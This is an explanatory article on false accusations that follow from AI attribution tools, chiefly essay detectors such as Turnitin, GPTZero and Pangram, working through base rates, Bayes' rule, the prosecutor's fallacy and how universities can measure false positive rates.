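# False accusations when AI is used to decide who wrote or did something

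## What attribution systems claim and how their errors are counted

Schools, online platforms, police forces and governments use AI systems to help decide who wrote or did something. A system may estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay, whether an anonymous account belongs to a particular person, whether a face in a video matches a suspect's photograph, or which state's hackers broke into a network. Each answer is an attribution, a claim that a particular person, group or kind of source produced a text or carried out an act. Some attributions are wrong, and a person wrongly identified can lose a degree or a job, or spend months in jail.

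Both the software and the institution that acts on its output can introduce errors, as a case at Australian Catholic University (ACU) shows. Turnitin's AI detector highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay as likely machine-written. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that the university accused the student based on that highlighted essay alone. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. ACU's integrity officers were asking accused students for notes and internet search histories, and this student handed over dozens of pages to show that they had not used AI. The students Bergin interviewed waited months before the university cleared them.

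The software's part ended with the highlighted report. Turnitin had set a threshold, the score above which a system flags a case. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, a guide for instructors, the report shows no figure for scores from 1% to 19% because false positives are more common in that range. A score of 84% was therefore a flag, and since the student had not done what it implied, it was a false positive. It became a false accusation, meaning a charge, penalty or public naming that rests on a wrong attribution, when people at ACU acted on it. There, the lecturer in charge of a unit refers suspected cases and integrity staff pursue them. If the lecturer had looked at the student's drafts and dropped the matter, Turnitin's error would have been the same, but the student would not have faced a charge.

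Turnitin tells instructors in the same guide not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said that the university immediately dismissed any case with no other evidence. The student's account is inconsistent with her statement. So are emails and documents obtained by Bergin's employer, the broadcaster ABC, which suggest that the university regularly relied on the report alone. In March 2025 ACU (2025) told staff that it would switch the indicator off.

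### Detection, verification and identification

Turnitin's detector had no information about the student. Its output was only about what kind of source the words came from, which is one of three questions people use attribution systems to answer. Detection systems try to determine whether an AI made something, verification systems whether a particular named person made it, and identification systems which of many people made it.

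Software that checks essays does detection, but teachers usually want something closer to verification, which would establish whether a particular student did the work. Stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing style, can address that question more directly by comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing. Talking with the student about the essay's argument can also help answer it more directly.

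Finding out who runs an anonymous account is usually an identification task. An investigator searches a pool of candidates, such as a company's staff after a leak, for the person whose writing style or habits fit best. If the investigator already suspects someone, the task narrows to verification, and if the question is whether the account is a bot, it becomes detection.

Face recognition uses much the same technology for verification and identification. In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system compares the face in front of it with one stored template. In identification, such as a police search that runs a video still against a collection of photographs, it makes one comparison per photograph, and each has its own chance of a false match. If the culprit is not in the collection, every name the search returns is wrong, and the only correct output is abstention, or naming no one.

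To identify who carried out a cyberattack, analysts compare the attacker's malware, servers and working habits with those of known hacking groups, and then link a group to a state. This is less clear-cut than other kinds of identification because analysts have no closed list of candidates, and an attacker can plant evidence that points at someone else (a false flag).

None of the three questions settles whether anybody broke a rule. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) divides the path from an essay to a punishment into four claims, each stronger than the last: the text resembles machine writing, a machine produced it, this student used AI, and this student violated the rules. No claim implies the next, so each needs its own evidence, and a text detector can help support only the first two at most. A student may have written an essay and still have used forbidden help, while another may have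 used AI within the rules, such as a grammar tool that the course allowed.

### How text detectors work

Many detectors start by measuring how predictable a text's words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity summarises how improbable the words actually used were. Suppose the words in a four-word passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each word's surprisal, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, which gives 1, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 1.5, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. A passage with probabilities of 1/16, 1/2, 1/32 and 1/4 averages 3 bits and has a perplexity of 8, the same as if each word had been one of eight equally likely options. Language models tend to produce words that language models assign high probability, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

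Low perplexity is weak evidence of machine writing on its own, because the detector sees the answer without the prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because those two words rarely appear together. Their method, Binoculars, divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising a closely related model's predictions are under the first. The divisor estimates how surprising machine-written text would be in the same context, so an odd topic raises both numbers and its effect largely cancels out. Human text scores around 1. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the 0.901 threshold under which Binoculars labels a text as machine-written.

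Other detectors learn from examples. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built several kinds in *Detecting the Machine*. The simplest fit a standard classifier to 22 features that a person can observe in the text, such as variation in sentence length, comma density and the share of hedging words. The larger ones are pretrained language models, further trained in full on thousands of texts labelled human or machine. A classifier can use any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to authorship. Machine answers in such collections tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya and colleagues paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length to keep their classifiers from scoring well by measuring length. Commercial products work similarly. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the company GPTZero's detector as a deep network trained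 on human, AI and mixed documents, with a separate output for each sentence.

Schnell sets a limit on all of these methods by imagining a perfect detector. Suppose that human writers and AI models each draw their essays from a known probability distribution over all possible texts, and that the two sources are equally common. The best possible detector computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the essay is under the AI distribution than under the human one, and picks the likelier source. It still errs on texts that either source could have produced, and its average error is half the overlap between the two distributions. With an overlap of 10%, no detector can be wrong less than 5% of the time. Longer texts may shrink the overlap, and better software brings a detector closer to the minimum error. Real detectors also lack the human distribution. Binoculars, for example,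 contains two language models but no model of human writing.

### What "98% AI" can mean

In Schnell's example, an instructor pastes an essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". The number could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of the text that AI wrote, or how closely the text resembles AI writing. Vendors report both of the first two as percentages.

GPTZero's percentage is the model's confidence in its classification of the whole document, and "100% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. In one example from GPTZero, 98% is the probability that an article was entirely AI-generated. Turnitin's percentage is the share of qualifying text (sentences of continuous prose) that the software marks as likely machine-written. Pangram, another vendor, also reports a share. In Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a score of 30%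 on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages have patterns typical of a language model.

Share-based and probability-based scores can differ widely for the same essay. If a student writes nine pages and pastes in a tenth from ChatGPT, an accurate share-based tool should report about 10%. An accurate probability-based tool should report a near-zero chance that AI wrote the whole essay and a near-100% chance that the essay is mixed. This is why Adam and colleagues gave their detector a separate "mixed" class. They point out that a score of 50% alone could mean either full confidence that AI wrote half the text or 50% confidence that AI wrote all of it.

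Binoculars measures how closely a text resembles machine output. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that its score reflects how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well within the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Three of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. Binoculars also confidently classified strings of random tokens, which no person would write, as human. These results are not errors in measuring likeness to machine output, but treating them as findings about who wrote a text would be a serious error in a disciplinary hearing.

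An accuser wants to know how probable it is, given the score, that the student did what the charge alleges. The 84% on the paramedic student's essay was the share of the text that the software had marked, and ACU could not tell from it how likely the marking was to be right.

Even a score that is a probability may not be the probability the reader has in mind. The scheme that Adam and colleagues describe classes a text as AI if a person wrote it and an AI then polished it. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* instead treats "mixed" as the correct result for a human article polished by ChatGPT, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. A student who had used ChatGPT to fix the prose would need to know which definition applied. The probability also depends on the training data. Baidya and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of human and machine texts, and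 a score of 0.98 from a classifier trained this way may not be the right probability in a class where few students cheat. Correcting for that requires Bayes' rule, and calibration measures whether stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs.

### Counting errors in 100 cases

Suppose a detector checks 100 essays, and somebody later finds out for certain how each was written. "Guilty" here means that the student did the thing in question.

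| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Innocent | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

If a detector checks 100 cases, 25 of them guilty, it might flag 20 of the guilty cases and 3 of the innocent ones. The base rate is the share of all cases that are guilty, here 25%. Recall is the share of guilty cases flagged, 20 of 25, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases flagged, 3 of 75, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, 20 of 23, or 87%.

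People confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged student is innocent. In this table, the detector wrongly flags 3 students, who make up 4% of the 75 innocent students but 13% of the 23 flagged students. A vendor can measure the false positive rate in a laboratory on texts known to be written by humans. Precision, the share of flagged students who are guilty, also depends on the base rate in the classroom where the detector is used, so a vendor cannot state it in advance.

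A fifth figure, accuracy, combines both kinds of error. Here it is 92%, because the detector classified 92 of the 100 essays correctly. A detector that never flagged anybody would score 75% on the same essays, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy quoted alone.

All of these numbers except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the school raised the threshold until the detector flagged 15 guilty students and one innocent one, recall would fall to 60%, the false positive rate to 1.3%, and precision would rise to 94%. Recall means very little without the false positive rate, so researchers often fix that rate first and report the resulting recall. Adam and colleagues fix it at 1% in their comparison with open-source detectors, and Hans and colleagues fix it at 0.01%, or one innocent text in 10,000.

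The table also depends on who is counted as guilty. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model reword the abstracts of papers published between 2013 and 2015, before such tools were in common use. With a threshold of 0.50, Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts and none of the originals. Those flags are correct if any AI rewording is an offence, but they are false positives if the rules allow AI help with language and the offence is having an AI do the work.

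Institutions rarely have enough information to fill in all four cells. ACU said that it dismissed about a quarter of its 2024 misconduct referrals after investigation. That figure covers every kind of misconduct and depends on lecturers' decisions to refer students as well as on the software. It also cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate, which requires knowing how many innocent students the detector checked and did not flag.

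## How base rates determine how many flagged people are innocent

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays (its recall) and 1% of human-written ones (its false positive rate). If AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that AI wrote, is about 90%. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the detector flags 80 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Precision falls to about 45%, so more than half of the flagged students did nothing wrong, even though the detector's recall and false positive rate have not changed.

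| Base rate | AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

Once AI-written essays are a small minority, the number of false flags hardly changes as they become rarer, because people already write nearly all the essays. The number of correct flags keeps falling, so false flags eventually make up most of the total.

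The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Of all essays, b × r is the share that are AI-written and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are human-written and flagged. At a base rate of 1%, the share of flagged essays that are AI-written is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099), or 45%.

The rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of guilt after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by r/f, the likelihood ratio of a flag. Here r/f is 80, so at a base rate of 1% the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 80 to 99. A flag from this detector is more likely right than wrong only if AI wrote more than one essay in 81. For 95% of its flags to be right, the base rate must be at least about 19%.

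A higher false positive rate makes the problem much worse. Schnell considers a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote an essay by only 19. Its precision is 16% when AI wrote 1% of the essays and 95% when AI wrote half of them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-made images at a base rate of 1%, which it treats as plausible for a general stream of content. One detector has a precision of 57%, while a system that combines several detectors has a precision of 13% because its false positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

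### From a 1% error rate to 750 papers

When Turnitin launched its AI detector in 2023, it claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applies that rate to the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. If the detector had existed then, it could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them.

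The calculation treats every paper as honest, which was nearly true for 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November of that year. If AI had written a tenth of the papers, the detector would have wrongly flagged 675 and, with 80% recall, correctly flagged 6,000. So 750 is a fair estimate of how many honest papers are at risk, but it doesn't measure how likely any one flag is to be right. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* repeats Vanderbilt's calculation and advises every institution to publish the false positive rate it assumes and apply it to its own number of submissions.

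The risk also builds up for each student. Someone who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree faces the 1% risk 40 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of never being flagged is 0.99 to the power 40, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays. Essays from before ChatGPT are almost certainly free of AI, so any flag on them is a false positive. At its loosest setting, which counts "mixed" and low-confidence results, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays, but 6.4% of the 2020 applicants had at least one essay flagged. If errors had been independent across essays, 6.8% of applicants would have had one.

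### Why some honest writers face far more risk than others

It is doubtful that detector errors on one student's essays are independent, because a person who writes formal, predictable prose tends to write it every time. Karr and colleagues describe detector errors as "structured, not random". In the abstracts they studied, long words and academic vocabulary went with higher detector scores outside science and engineering, while text full of symbols scored lower even after AI had rewritten it.

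*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives each student a separate false positive rate. An average of 1% could, for example, come from 90% of students with a rate of 0.1% and 10% with a rate of 9.1%. Over 40 honest essays, a student in the larger group has a 4% chance of at least one flag, and a student in the smaller group has a 98% chance. Overall, 13% of students would be falsely flagged at least once, compared with 33% if every student had a 1% rate. However, students in the smaller group would receive an average of three or four false flags each.

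Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also differs between the groups. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group and the detector flags 80% of those essays, 99% of flags in the larger group are correct, compared with 49% in the smaller group. The university would see only the overall figure of 90%. Repeated flags on one student are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same writing style may have triggered all of them.

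The admissions data cannot show whether errors cluster this strongly. With only five essays per person, the split described above would have lowered the 2020 applicant figure from 6.8% to about 5.6%, and the 6.4% that Isley and colleagues measured is too imprecise to distinguish between those two figures.

Garland also derives a minimum false positive rate from the overlap between one student's writing and AI output, the same kind of overlap that limits Schnell's perfect detector. If the two overlap by 95%, a detector that flags 80% of AI texts must also flag at least 75% of that student's honest ones. If a tenth of students write that much like an AI model, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%. This limit holds for any detector that uses one text and no other information about its writer.

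Garland chose those values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. They look too pessimistic for the applicants in the admissions study. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's strictest setting falsely flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of human-written essays. If the detector catches 80% of AI essays at that setting, Garland's inequality implies that at most 0.4% of applicants write that much like AI. The clustering argument still holds, but the group of people who could face most of the risk may be small.

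### Base-rate neglect and the prosecutor's fallacy

Even highly trained people tend to ignore the base rate. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes the classic experiment, which Casscells and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. They told doctors that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. They then asked how likely a person who tested positive was to have the disease, if the doctor knew nothing about the person's symptoms. The answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people test positive along with the one who is ill. Only 18% of the doctors gave that answer. Another 45% answered 95%, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

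Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. An early explanation was that people judge by how well the evidence fits a typical case and pay too little attention to how common such cases are. Johnson and Tubau report that this does not explain the errors in general, because the errors change with the form of the question and some people make the opposite mistake, answering with the base rate alone. Stating the disease problem as counts of people can help, and 72% of Cosmides and Tooby's participants solved it in that form.

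Some professionals still neglect base rates. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons did so to varying degrees when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and has a scan with 85% recall and a 25% false positive rate. A positive result raises the chance of a fracture only to about 15%.

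*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) calls the same mistake in court the prosecutor's fallacy and gives an example from an experienced deputy district attorney. The prosecutor reasoned that if a defendant shares the culprit's blood type and 10% of people have that type, an innocent defendant would have a 10% chance of matching, so this defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. The paper compares this to deciding that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer because all lawyers own briefcases and only 10% of people do. So few people are lawyers that most briefcase owners are not lawyers. If the other evidence put the chance of guilt at 20%, the blood match should raise it to 71%.

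They also named the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy. A lawyer commits it by arguing that a match on a blood type found in 1% of people proves nothing, because 10,000 residents of a city of a million have that type. But almost none of those 10,000 are suspects, and the match has ruled out 99% of the people who might otherwise have been suspects.

Thompson and Schumann tested how wording affects these errors by giving 144 students a case about a masked robber whose hair was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half of the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. In the first group, 22% put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer the prosecutor's fallacy gives, compared with 4% in the second. On average, though, the students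 underestimated the probability of guilt, putting it at 63% when Bayes' rule applied to their own initial estimates gave 93%.

In a second experiment, 73 students read an argument based on each fallacy. Fifty accepted the defence's argument, 21 accepted the prosecution's, and 16 rejected both.

A lecturer who reads "1% false positive rate" and concludes that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone who argues from Vanderbilt's 750 papers that a flag is worthless commits the defence attorney's fallacy, because a flag from the detector in the opening example multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence.

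### Estimating a base rate nobody knows

Applying Bayes' rule requires a base rate, which universities rarely have, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, and 61% had used it to explain concepts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12% had put AI text directly into assessed work. The base rate may be close to 94% if the rules ban all AI, but it is much lower if they ban only pasting in AI text.

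Even 12% is too high a base rate for a single essay, because the poll asked whether students had ever put AI text straight into their work. If those students did so in one essay out of ten, 1.2% of essays would contain such text, and the example detector's precision would be 49%. If they did so in every essay, precision would be 92%. Some students may not have admitted it, which would make the true figure higher.

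False flags cannot exceed the false positive rate multiplied by the number of essays, so the share of essays flagged also puts a lower limit on the share of flags that are correct. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 5% of essays, at most 1% of all essays can be falsely flagged, so at least 80% of the flags are correct. If it flags only 1.2% of essays, as few as one flag in six may be correct.

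With a figure for recall as well, the university can estimate the base rate itself:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (5% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 5.1%. The calculation is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites work that applied it to scientific preprints, and work on peer reviews and Wikipedia articles that subtracted only the false positive rate to get a lower bound. For its own estimates of AI text on the web, the paper measures the errors of six detectors separately by language and text length, partly on 30 web crawls from before capable language models existed. It includes the uncertainty in those errors in its final range.

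All of these methods depend on having the right false positive rate for the people in question. If the true rate is 3% instead of 1%, a 5% flag rate guarantees only that at least 40% of the flags are correct. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of medical articles in March 2025, compared with between 0% and 2.2% a month before generative AI became popular. Even with a 2.2% false positive rate, about four in five of the March 2025 flags would be correct. In a month when the detector flagged only 3% of articles, the same error rate could account for most of the flags.

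### Screening everyone or testing a suspect

The base rate also depends on whom the institution tests. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* uses the example of a proposal to screen everyone for mild cognitive impairment, which about 1% of the population has. The test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the condition. Among 10,000 people, it would find 80 real cases and raise 495 false alarms, so only 14% of positive results would be correct. Among people over 60, about 5% have the condition, so 46% of positive results would be correct.

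A detector's flag is much more reliable when an instructor checks one essay because its references do not exist than when a university screens every essay. If the false references alone make it 30% likely that AI wrote the essay, a flag from the example detector raises that probability to 97%. If the university screens every essay and the base rate is 1%, the same flag raises it only to 45%. The same arithmetic applies to searches of large pools for one culprit and scans of AI users for rare misuse, where base rates are even lower.

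This advantage exists only if the earlier suspicion rests on real evidence and is independent of the detector. An instructor's sense that an essay "sounds like AI" may meet neither condition. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays the officers rated as more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classed 68% as AI, so a hunch roughly doubled the odds. With a base rate of 1%, a hunch of that quality followed by a flag gives a probability of about 63% that the essay is AI-written, but only if the two are independent. They probably are not, because a reader and a detector may both be reacting to the same smooth, predictable prose, in which case the instructor is counting the same evidence twice.

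### Whether AI use is now common enough

Examples in which many flagged people are innocent assume that cheating is rare, but in some settings it no longer is. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 29.4% of one programme's essays, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% before ChatGPT. If the false positive rate has stayed the same, about 99% of the 2025 flags are correct. The programme had told applicants not to use generative AI, so most of the flagged essays would also have broken its rules.

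Mathematical proofs show a similar jump. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical text, set to a false positive rate of 0.01%. It flagged 0.008% of a sample of proofs in preprints from 2018, 2019 and 2021. By August 2026 it flagged 17.6%, so nearly all of the August 2026 flags must be correct, although many of the authors were allowed to use AI.

It is therefore out of date to presume that most flags on unsupervised, high-stakes essays in 2026 are false, at least for a detector with error rates this low. In a supervised class test where nobody has a device, though, the base rate is close to zero, so nearly every flag is false. The admissions estimate also assumes that honest applicants in 2025 write as applicants did in 2020, but people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up some of its habits.

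A high base rate of cheating does not make an honest applicant less likely to be flagged. The chance that GPTZero's strictest setting would flag at least one of an honest person's five essays was between 0.5% and 1.4% a year before ChatGPT, and it does not fall when more people cheat. Widespread cheating does make a false flag harder to contest, because an official who knows that 99% of flags are correct has good statistical grounds for disbelieving the applicant.

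The base rate also depends on which group an applicant is placed in. Isley and colleagues found that 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones had at least one essay flagged. An official who put those figures into Bayes' rule would treat the same flag as stronger evidence against an international applicant than against an American one, because of what other international applicants had done.

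## Measuring a text detector's errors on the people it will judge

A vendor's published false positive rate comes from the texts the vendor tested, so a university that wants the rate for its own students has to measure it. The university collects texts that people certainly wrote without AI, runs the detector on them and counts the flags, all of which are false positives. Most of the work is finding enough texts that resemble the ones the detector will be used on.

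### Collecting texts that people certainly wrote

The usual proof that a person wrote a text is that it dates from before ChatGPT's release. Recent essays can't be used to measure a detector's errors, because nobody knows for certain who wrote them, and a second detector can't settle the question. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors on 1,000 newspaper articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. In each of those 118 cases one detector was wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

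Researchers use different cut-off dates for the texts they count as human. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors using only peer reviews from 2017 or earlier. Isley and colleagues counted admissions essays from 2022 as human, although the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. Pangram labelled 1.4% of the 2020 essays, 1.6% of the 2021 essays and 2.8% of the 2022 essays as AI or mixed. If a few applicants in 2022 already had AI writing tools, some of those flags were correct. An earlier cut-off removes that doubt, but older texts are less like current student writing. Supervised writing is both recent and human, but students produce it under time limits and without the sources they would use at home.

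The test texts must also resemble the texts the detector will judge. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of prose, such as vocabulary size and readability. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97 on a benchmark whose human texts were mostly fiction, but 0.80 on one drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Classifiers did much worse on texts from a different collection than the one they were trained on, and the features that mattered most differed between the two benchmarks. A low error rate on news articles is therefore weak evidence that a detector will be accurate on laboratory reports.

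Garland proposes an audit that a university could run before it adopts a detector. The university groups essays known to be human-written by the writer's first language, degree programme and year of study, and measures the false positive rate in each group. It repeats the test for each type of assignment, because a 500-word summary of a set article leaves less room for student and AI writing to differ than a personal reflection does. It also runs the detector on AI-written answers to the same assignments, since a detector that never flags anything has no false positives. Garland advises against using the detector for any combination of group and task where it fails.

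The test has to use the same version of the software as the real decisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out in its own evaluation that vendors change their products without notice. Pangram, for example, has changed quickly. The newspaper researchers used version 2, Saha and colleagues 3.0, Isley and colleagues 3.1, Karr and colleagues 3.2 and Epoch AI 3.3.2.

How the university prepares the text also affects the detector's labels. Isley and colleagues stripped headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting from the applications before their final run. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A university that tests the detector on clean text but judges students on files with headers and pasted questions hasn't measured its error rate on the files it judges.

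The threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. Fast-DetectGPT is an open detector that, like Binoculars, works from a language model's word probabilities. Saha and colleagues set its threshold just high enough to flag none of a set of referees' reports from 2013 to 2015, and it then flagged 0.2% of the human reports in their test. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, set the threshold at the midpoint of a scale they had constructed, and it flagged 25.2% of human-written manuscripts. The texts also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. The stricter threshold also made the detector miss more AI text. It caught only about 70% of the fully AI-written reports in the harder half of Saha and colleagues' test.

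### What a test with no errors proves

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts sampled from RAID, a public benchmark. Neither product flagged any, and the paper reports a false positive rate of zero. But a detector with a true rate of 1% would still have a 13% chance (0.99^200) of flagging none of 200 independent texts, so the result does not rule out a rate of 1%.

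A detector with false positive rate p flags none of n independent human texts with probability (1 − p)^n. If a test produces no flags, the highest rate still reasonably possible is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. That rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) for small p and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector flags none of 200 texts, its false positive rate could still reasonably be as high as 1.5%. A university needs about 300 texts without a flag to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

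The rule applies to each group separately. Suppose a university tests 600 old essays, 60 of them by students who speak English as a second language, and the detector flags none. The false-positive rate over all students is probably below 0.5%, but for the second-language group the test can rule out only rates above 5%. Reporting only the overall figure would hide this greater uncertainty about the students the university has most reason to worry about.

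The rule also assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI tested 495 passages of about 500 words, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any, which gives an upper limit of 0.6%. The passages came from 99 writers, five from each. If a detector tends to err on all of a person's work or none of it, the sample is closer to 99 tests than 495, and the limit rises to 3%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

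When a detector does make errors, the report should give an interval around the observed rate. In the same test, Originality.ai, a third commercial product, wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 passages, or 3.8%. If the passages are treated as independent, the 95% interval is 2.5% to 5.9%. Sixteen of the 19 errors were in fiction, where the rate was 9.7% and the interval 6% to 15%. In blogs and scientific writing together, the rate was under 1%.

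A confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty from random sampling. If a university tested a detector on 3,000 essays by native speakers, it would get a narrow interval but learn little about the detector's errors on other people's essays. Public benchmarks carry a further risk, because a vendor may have trained its detector on them. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the reports they used, which come from a public dataset, might have been in the training data of Pangram and GPTZero. A university's own unpublished essays are much less likely to be in a detector's training data.

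### From the TOEFL essays to the current commercial detectors

Much of the concern about non-native writers comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. With only 91 essays, the 95% confidence interval for a single detector with that rate would be roughly 51% to 71%, and even the low end is unacceptable. Garland notes that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools the same year and found that none reached 80% accuracy.

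These results are for detectors from 2023, but some open detectors are still as bad. Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on 104,752 unedited documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors that rely on simple word statistics flagged over 99% of the documents. A 2019 classifier built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 93.1%, while Binoculars and three other methods flagged 0.6% or less.

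The highest rates partly reflect how Park and colleagues set the cut-offs. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For one of the word-statistics detectors, this meant flagging any text whose average log-probability per word-piece was above −5. The scores they report imply that a typical human manuscript was around −3, so nearly every manuscript would be flagged. They warn that the absolute rates depend on this procedure. Some of their figures also conflict. One table gives the rate for a detector called RADAR as 88.3%, and another gives it as 75.8%. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the texts. The study is good evidence that a free detector with an untested threshold can be useless, but it tested no commercial products.

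The best independent evidence on commercial detectors starts with *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). The study collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write counterparts of similar length and content. Later evaluations used other kinds of text. The table shows how often the two leading detectors labelled human writing as AI in each evaluation, excluding "mixed" labels where the detector gives them.

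| Evaluation | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 research abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Saha and colleagues | Referees' reports, 2017 or earlier | 0% | 1.0% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from a public benchmark | 0% | 0% |
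| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 published writers | 0% | 0% |

No single row is strong evidence about a rate as low as 0.1%, but the agreement across genres and research teams is convincing. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and Pangram supported Karr and colleagues' work and some of Saha and colleagues' tests, but Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, got similar results.

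These products also catch most wholly AI-written text. Epoch AI had three leading models write 297 passages from short prompts. Pangram caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the models were given five passages by a particular author and wrote in the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, each product missed at least about a quarter of the imitations.

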